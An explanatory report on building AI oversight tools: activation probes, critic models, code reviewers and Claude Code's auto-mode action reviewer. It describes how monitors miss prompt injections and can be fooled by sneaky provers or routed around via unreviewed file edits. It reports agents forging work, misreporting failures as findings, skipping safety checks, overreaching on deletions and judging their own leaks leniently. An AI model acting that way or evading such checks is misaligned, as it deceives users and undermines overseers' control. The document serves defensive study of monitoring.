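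The probe is recurrent and carries a running summary from one token to the next, so it can use earlier messages to classify a command. In one synthetic session, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing data as routine clean-up. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while a text classifier based on the Kimi K3 model flagged neither.

Alfano and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. On the test set, the results were:

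| | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Sessions with harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.83% | 7.21% | 1.59% | 0.85% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |

At the 5% setting, the two detectors are almost equally good at telling whether a session contains harm, and the probe's advantage is mainly in locating it. Much of that advantage comes from training on labelled passages. Similar probes trained on one label per session were slightly better at ranking whole sessions but much worse at locating the harmful passages. A developer who only wants to suspend accounts could therefore label whole sessions instead of passages.

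The comparison also favours the probe because it had specialised training, whereas Kimi K3 is a general model that was given a written policy and read each passage once. On single requests outside a longer session, the text classifiers did better at low false positive rates. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

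The probe performed worse in real use than on synthetic data. At the 1% setting, it caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the researchers' simulated attacks, but 72.7% of harmful sessions from deployment. Anyone who builds a detector from synthetic attacks should expect a similar drop and measure it before relying on the detector.

Running the probe added a small overhead. On its own additional processor, it reduced the service's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When it shared a processor with the model, it reduced output by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

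### Training from a handful of examples

Developers can collect a million labelled passages only for misuse that people can imitate in bulk. For rarer behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developer, they may have only a few confirmed cases alongside thousands of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested activation probes with so few positive examples.

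In one study, researchers trained probes on one to ten positive examples (examples of the behaviour to detect). They paired these with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had, which was 1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best probes. The extra negatives probably help by showing the probe how much ordinary cases vary, so that it doesn't mistake an accidental feature of a few positive examples for the behaviour itself. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

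Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold with synthetic examples made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's writing style. Some of the synthetic spam messages were nearly identical.

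These results support keeping every harmless example, but they don't show that three confirmed cases of deception are enough to build a dependable detector. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. The extra harmless examples also helped little when the researchers applied their email probes to spam in text messages, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell slightly. A developer with only a few examples of a serious harm would need to know how the probe performs on cases that look different, but would have hardly any examples to spare for testing.

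### Attacks from unfamiliar sources

Even a large training set covers only the attacks its makers collected. To simulate a new attack, David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on 12 of 13 public datasets and tested them on the one left out. They did this for each dataset in turn, with three open models. Nine of the datasets contained attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections.

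They also tried a cheap improvement. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and the system then removes the instruction so that it has no effect on the model's reply. Tillman and Mossing had already found that instructions of this kind help probes cope with unfamiliar data. Averaged over the nine datasets with attacks, the results were:

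| Model | AUROC without instruction | AUROC with instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

The instruction is worth adding because it adds little overhead. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much, which suggests that classifying makes the activations easier to separate. Naming the real classes mattered more at the strict threshold, where the A/B instruction reduced recall on Llama.

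Even with the better instruction, the probes missed about half or more of the unfamiliar attacks on every model. The averages include some near-total failures. On one set of prompt injections, the Qwen probe caught only 0.5% of the attacks despite an AUROC of 0.90. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a similar gap in a test of hijacked agents, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

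One reason for such failures is that training rewards a probe for using any difference between the harmful and harmless examples, even one unrelated to harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies this concern to agents, and cites an earlier deception probe that flagged conversations about deception even when the model answered honestly. The "quirky" model experiments had the same flaw when a detector could succeed by picking up on an unfamiliar name.

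*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested three methods of identifying a harmful action from readings taken before an agent acts. It reported negative results for all three, across three families of models. In a situation that invites blackmail, for example, a probe might give the same warning whether the agent was about to send the threat or decline to. A developer can check for this by including both outcomes of the same situation in the test set. If the scores don't separate them, the probe may still help decide which sessions need a closer look, but blocking an action requires a check on the action itself.

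## Building a critic that looks for faults in another model's work

A critic can explain what is wrong with an action, whereas a probe only produces a score. A person can check that explanation against the work, and the author can use it to make a correction.

### Why finding a fault can be easier than doing the work

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critics on tasks including logic puzzles, which show why finding a fault can be easier than finding a solution. In one puzzle, a model has to set nine variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, which gives it 512 possible settings to search. To refute a wrong answer, a critic only has to name one condition that fails, and anyone can confirm this by checking the three variables in it.

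Ordinary work is only partly like this. One crash proves that a program has a bug, but nobody can give the critic a complete list of the conditions that a correct program must meet, so the work may still be faulty when the critic reports nothing. The fault may also be an omission. In one of the researchers' examples, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the summary left out that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

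Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate critiques written by people. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had the models' critiques. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that someone had written to mislead. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

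The models could also give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer had a flaw. Their critiques lagged behind these verdicts, and the gap did not clearly narrow as the models grew, which suggests that a model may have information about a flaw that its critique leaves out. A developer can therefore ask a critic for both, and send the work to a person when the verdict is "flawed" but the critique doesn't identify a convincing flaw.

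### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

To train a critic, a developer needs work whose faults somebody already knows. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved this by paying contractors to put the faults in. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, in four steps:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
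2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, including the description from step 1.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the critic so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

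The contractors could judge a critique more consistently because they knew what it should have caught. Critics trained on data without the inserted bugs did much worse.

The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors who help train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors who did not know where each critique came from preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because the inserted bugs closely resembled the training data.

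McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular software libraries. But a critic that makes more comments also makes more false ones. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people. Training made these errors less frequent than in ChatGPT, but they were still common, and an invented bug can lead a programmer to change code that already works.

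To control the length of the list, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of problems listed

Suppose a critique listing two problems scores 3 and one listing five scores 2, and k is added to the score for each problem listed. If k is 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 2.5, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If k is 0.5, they are 4 and 4.5, so the longer one does. The developer can therefore raise k to miss fewer bugs or lower it to get fewer invented ones, without retraining the critic.

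A person can also filter the critic's list of faults. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own.

CriticGPT was also useful beyond code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so the difference does not mean CriticGPT quadrupled the number of flaws found.

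### Training a critic against a model that tries to fool it

Contractors can insert only so many bugs, but a second model can also produce subtly wrong work if it is rewarded for fooling the critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a critic and such a model together on grade-school maths problems with known answers.

A model called the prover is meant to write convincing solutions that are correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. The critic, called the verifier, gives each solution a score, V, for how likely it is to be correct, but no explanation. Ideally, the verifier accepts all the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

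Training runs in rounds, and each round has two phases. The verifier goes first. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and training raises

σ(V of the correct solution − V of the wrong one)

where σ converts the difference into a probability that the verifier has ranked the pair correctly. If the scores are 1 and −1, this probability is 88%. If they are the wrong way round, it is 12%, and training makes a bigger adjustment.

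The prover then trains by reinforcement learning on different problems. Its reward depends on its role and on how far its solution scores above the average for that problem and role. For a solution scoring 2 points above average, the rewards are:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
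| Correct or wrong, average or below | −1 | −1 |

Each round ends when the verifier scores the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then add that round's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again from the original models, so each new verifier trains on wrong solutions that fooled earlier ones.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack them, using three different rewards. Later verifiers took longer to fool. When the verifier's initial training had used a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had used a thousandth as much, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that their tests were far from complete.

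Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Badly chosen training settings could also explain either result.

Training also worked less well when the reward gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths, a shortcut similar to those that probes sometimes use.

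The game also changed how the prover wrote. A prover trained only to get the right answer reached the highest accuracy in maths, but people with 45 seconds to judge each solution struggled to follow its work. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds and stayed easy to judge. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in a pilot study, which the researchers consider potentially flawed.

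The method depends on known answers, because someone has to tell the prover and verifier which solutions are wrong. Most real work has no answer key, so a critic may have to use the finished product to judge its quality. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, built such a critic for a test in which agents attempt 240 real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a news report on the test, the critic acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots, compares the work with the client's brief and sends it back for correction until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

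CAIS credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects to a standard a client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier. But the newer agents also used stronger models, so these figures don't show how much the critic contributed.

CAIS also tried and failed to replace its human graders with AI ones. After calibration on older models, the AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. Even a critic that reasons well will miss such faults if it can't operate the relevant software.

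### OpenAI's code reviewer

In programming, a critic can have the tools it needs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

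Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding text. Suppose a programmer renames a function throughout one file, but another file still uses the old name. The changed lines look correct. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for the old name, and one that can run the program can see it fail.

OpenAI gave both abilities to GPT-5 and found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Specialised training improved it further. Recall and precision both rose because the reviewer had better evidence, whereas changing only the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other.

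Where the trade-off did apply, OpenAI chose precision, reasoning that programmers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer and it will then catch no bugs. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) explained that GPT-5 finds more of the real problems when told to list every possible one, but also makes many wrong comments. When told to report only serious bugs it is sure about, it makes fewer wrong comments but misses more real problems.

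### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether the reviewer should speak. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

The checking cost applies to every comment, because the programmer has to read it and investigate before knowing whether it is right. Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later repairs, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

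60p − 5 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 20

This is positive when p is above 20/75, or about 27%. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 17.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 5 minutes.

In general, with saving s, checking cost c and false-alarm cost f, a comment is worth making when

p > (c + f) / (s + f)

The answer varies widely with the kind of fault, as some invented cases show:

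| Possible fault | Saving | Checking cost | False-alarm cost | Worth reporting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 15 min | 27% |
| Spelling mistake in a programmer's note | 2 min | 5 min | 15 min | Never |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 min | 60 min | 15 min | Never |
| Security flaw that would take a week to clean up | 2,400 min | 60 min | 15 min | 3% |

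Trębacz recalled several occasions when a Codex comment on old code looked wrong at first, and it took an hour of investigation to show that Codex was right. A critic can make such comments worthwhile by reducing the time needed to check them, for instance by supplying a short test that makes the program fail.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the reviewer assigns its comments a 40% chance of being correct but only 20% are, each comment wastes 5 minutes on average instead of saving 10. The rule also treats each comment separately, but a programmer who has just read five false alarms may ignore the sixth comment even if it is right. The penalty for a false alarm should therefore include lost trust, which grows with the number of false alarms.

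How much a reviewer's mistakes matter also depends on who receives its comments. OpenAI lets customers adjust the balance with written instructions for each project, since a bug in a private research notebook matters less than one in a payment system. If the reviewer can block an agent's action, a missed fault may do much more harm than in any of these examples.

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automated graders check its attempts without anyone having to read their verdicts. If checking takes none of a person's time and a false alarm is as bad as losing 5 minutes, the threshold for flagging an ordinary bug falls from 27% to 5/65, or about 8%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let training graders be over-sensitive. These graders can also receive extra information about the task, whereas the reviewer that customers use often has to infer what the programmer intended.

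Using the same checker to grade code during training and to flag faults for programmers may cause problems in both roles. During training, the code-writing model might learn to score well by writing overcautious or stylised code that would frustrate users. A grader sensitive enough for training would also raise too many false alarms for programmers to tolerate.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI regards the reviewer as similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that its comments on AI-written code are less accurate, or that people respond differently to comments on code they did not write.

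These percentages don't measure the reviewer's precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change to satisfy a wrong one. They also don't measure what the reviewer missed. OpenAI came closer to measuring this by testing the reviewer on serious problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of them using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, which supports the idea that finding a fault takes less computation than doing the work. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's token budget, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

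### Whether critics favour their own work

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz acknowledges that this creates a risk that the writer will learn to avoid the reviewer's checks. Even without such learning, the reviewer may miss a fault because it has the same gap in knowledge as the writer. It may also notice the fault but judge it leniently because the work is its own or resembles its own.

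*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on the kinds of work done by staff at the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that made the same mistaken assumption would have approved the report. A model may also overrate its own work, as people do. The contractors who helped train CriticGPT typically rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did.

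A model may prefer its own answers for reasons other than favouritism. If it gets a maths problem wrong, it may choose its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On one set of maths problems, this correction removed nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still significantly favoured themselves. Either problem lets wrong answers through, but they need different remedies. Hiding which model wrote an answer may reduce favouritism, but it won't help a critic that lacks the knowledge to spot the error.

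Other studies disagree about how common the bias is and about its direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own work, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found some self-preference in every judge it tested. Judges based on Alibaba's Qwen models also tended to favour one another. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign that leading models were lenient towards their own families when grading answers about child safety. Developers therefore have to measure any bias in the critic they plan to use.

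The clearest evidence of leniency comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). The study asked models to rate the same action when it was presented as something the user had supplied in a new conversation and when it was presented as something the model had just done. Across ten models, ratings were often more favourable when the action was presented as the model's own.

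Models' bias toward their own work was stronger when the work was bad, which made their ratings less informative. When models rated their own software repairs in a new conversation, their ratings separated repairs that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the repair in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single response. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code written in response to a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the documents itself.

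Simply telling a model that it had written something did not produce the bias, and giving models more room to reason did not reliably remove it. Having the critic review work in a new conversation is therefore an easy precaution. Khullar and colleagues found little or no bias when the action came from another model or a person, so a critic tested on a stored collection of others' mistakes could look reliable and then perform worse on its own mistakes.

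### Reviewing with a different model

A reviewer model from another developer can't recognise the work as its own, and it may have different gaps from its training. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

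GPT-5.4 and Claude did about equally well alone but found partly different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that either found, while two runs of the Claude reviewer overlapped by 52%. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. The smallest Gemini model did no better than Claude.

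Song also found no significant benefit from moving Claude's review to a new session, which seems to conflict with the self-attribution results. One explanation is that the errors were planted, so Claude was not judging its own mistakes. The Claude records were also less reliable than the others, and the study excludes one run because much of it may not have been raw model output.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used mistakes that the models had really made. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original program or a corrected version:

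| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, which suggests that shared blind spots were not the main problem. Claude did somewhat better on the same drafts, by six programs. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke four times as many programs as it repaired. The reviewer's ability relative to the author's seems to matter more here than whether the two are related. Claude alone scored slightly higher than the best mixed pair, at about half the cost.

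A critic that only reports faults would have done less direct damage in this experiment, because the author could have rejected a bad suggestion. Letting the reviewer run the code might also have exposed some of the broken programs before it returned them.

Running the same reviewer twice is worth trying before paying for another developer's model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a trial in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same code and each found problems that the other missed. But only one of them could execute code, their token budgets differed and neither repeated its review, so the trial can't separate the effect of changing the model from ordinary variation between runs. If two runs of one model differ as much as single runs of two models, the benefit comes from repeating the review and doesn't require a second model.

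## Configuring a reviewer that approves or blocks an agent's actions

A programmer can ignore a bad comment from a code reviewer, but when a reviewer decides whether an agent's commands run, its mistakes can stop legitimate work or let a harmful command through before anyone notices. The developer has to choose which actions to send to the reviewer, what information to include, what rules the reviewer applies and what happens after a denial. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic explained most of these choices, and some rejected alternatives, when it introduced the mode in March 2026.

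Anthropic considered four reasons why an agent might act dangerously. The agent may overreach while trying to help, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to overreach and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of both. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

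### Which actions reach the reviewer

Reviewing every action would make the agent slow and expensive, so auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user has chosen to always allow | They run at once |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | They run at once, and the user can inspect them later through version control |
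| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere | The reviewer decides |

Users' own rules could defeat this arrangement. Someone tired of permission requests may have told Claude Code to allow any command that starts with "python", and a Python script can do almost anything. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written an always-allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad. Auto mode suspends the broad rules it recognises and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. A narrow rule can still let a dangerous option through, because the user who wrote it may not have anticipated everything that could follow the start of the command. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that suspends all always-allow rules for shell commands, though it delays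 each command.

The second tier leaves a bigger gap, because editing a file can have the same effect as running a command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 infrastructure requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. Of the agents' 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which never reached the reviewer. The gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked. In these tasks, agents often edited the files that record the system's state when the usual command-line tool was unavailable.

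Across all the tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Sending the file edits to the reviewer would have fixed only part of the problem, since the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately used vague requests, so their figure doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions. Their figure is probably more relevant to someone who gives an agent loose instructions about shared infrastructure. According to Anthropic's documentation, by November 2026 auto mode was sending edits to certain protected files to the reviewer even when the files were inside the project.

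### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, where the agent might claim, for example, that it "definitely" owns the files it is about to delete. Anthropic also removes tool results, since hostile instructions usually enter through them.

Suppose a file contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation". The reviewer never reads the file, but it sees that the agent's command would send secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block the command. Because the agent does read the file, a separate probe first scans tool results and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into issuing a command that looks authorised to the reviewer.

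Anthropic compared three versions on its set of overeager actions:

| What the reviewer received | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, agent's prose and tool results | Worse performance than without the prose and results |
| Tool calls only | The fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic adopted |

Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and limits how much the agent's framing can influence the reviewer. But the reviewer then can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to delete job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

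The reviewer also lacks facts about the agent's surroundings. Sending code to a private repository may be routine, while sending the same code to a public one is a leak, and the two commands can look alike. In August 2026, after outside testers had got attacks past the reviewer, Anthropic added some of this context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether the repository has any and passes the reviewer the result. The reviewer also considers whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, but this works only if the evidence reaches it. When Claude Code calls the reviewer directly, the output of a command that looks up a repository's visibility is removed, like any other tool result. The reviewer then treats the repository as private unless its name, its host or the user's messages suggest otherwise.

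In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers should judge a command by its effects, which may not be clear from its text. Their example is "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up instructions the project's Makefile contains. It might delete temporary files that the next build will recreate in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish between these cases.

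Their system, Caper, works in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment where the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, recording what the command does and withholding the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and access to credentials.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
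5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. They then varied what the reviewing model received:

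| Information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading the dialogue made the model more likely to block both dangerous tools and their safe twins. Adding predicted effects prevented more of the harm, but the model still blocked just as many safe twins. It approved nearly all of them only when it had observed effects. Including the dialogue with observed effects seemed to make the model's decisions worse overall, but the difference is about seven tasks, and each ran only once.

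The timing of the judgment and who makes it also matter. YoloFS, an earlier system in the comparison, shows the agent a summary of its own changes after each command and leaves it to the agent to undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks. On SABER, a broader set of risky programming tasks, they fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both reviewers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent was a GLM model, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's shipped product. The hidden-tool tasks also suit a reviewer that observes effects, so the smaller reduction on SABER is a fairer guide to the benefit.

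Caper adds only about half a second to each command it allows, and it raised the cost per task on SABER from $0.017 to $0.019. But running a command before deciding whether to allow it is safe only if its effects stay inside the environment. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email, so the network has to be off. A hostile program could also detect the test environment or delay its damage, and Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who tried either.

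### The reviewer's instructions

Auto mode's reviewer works from fixed instructions that Anthropic writes, with slots for local policy. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer should evaluate the script, and it should treat a chain of commands as a single action. It then checks the action against the block rules, looks for an exception and considers whether the user authorised the action.

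The March version had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it out, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar source or a credential it happened to find.
- Skipping safeguards or affecting other people, for example by changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

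Exceptions permit normally harmless actions that a rule would otherwise block, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. Any exception can also let an attack through. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in March that this one can let in a compromised new release of a package if the project doesn't specify an exact version. News of such an attack on a package called LiteLLM had come out that morning.

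The rules also change. In March they blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but by November the defaults allowed it, while still blocking any push that would leak secrets and all force-pushes, which overwrite the history on the server and can erase colleagues' work. Anyone who relies on a particular block should check that it is still on the list. A team that wants a person to approve every push can add a rule that prompts for approval, but the rule matches the text of the command, so it will miss a push that the agent writes differently.

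Authorisation is the hardest part to specify. The reviewer's instructions treat a request as permission for what it states and nothing more, so anything the agent chooses on its own remains unauthorised. Anthropic's examples show how narrowly this applies:

| User's words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Clean up my branches" | Does not authorise deleting a batch of branches |
| "Can we fix this?" | Counts as a question and authorises nothing |
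| "You can force-push" | Leaves the block in place, because it doesn't name a branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | Authorises that force-push, but not later ones |
| "Don't push" | Blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction |

The last of these can be lost in a long conversation. Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's memory, and if it drops the message "don't push", the restriction no longer applies. Anthropic recommends a permanent deny rule for anything that must not happen. Claude Code checks deny rules before it consults the reviewer, so neither the length of the conversation nor the reviewer's judgment affects them.

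### The trust boundary and local policy

Many of the block rules depend on what counts as outside the boundary. By default, auto mode's boundary contains only the project directory and the remote repositories the user had set up for it when the session began. An agent can't expand the boundary by adding a remote repository mid-session. A company's own storage and internal websites are also outside until someone lists them, so its first false alarms are likely to come from ordinary internal work.

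Administrators describe the boundary in plain prose, as they might to a new engineer. Anthropic suggests starting with the places where the company keeps its code and its main internal services, then adding others as false alarms occur. Listing a storage location lets the agent send data there but not delete what is already there. The policy can also name places that need extra protection, such as production servers or a database of customer records. Otherwise, the reviewer guesses which places need it from clues such as "prod" in a server's name.

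A company can add its own rules as well. Four levels determine which rule applies:

1. A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user has requested. Anthropic described this category among its August changes, and by default it covers sending code or secrets out. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
2. A soft denial blocks the action unless one of the next two levels overrides it.
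3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft denial.
4. A specific request from the user overrides any soft denial that remains.

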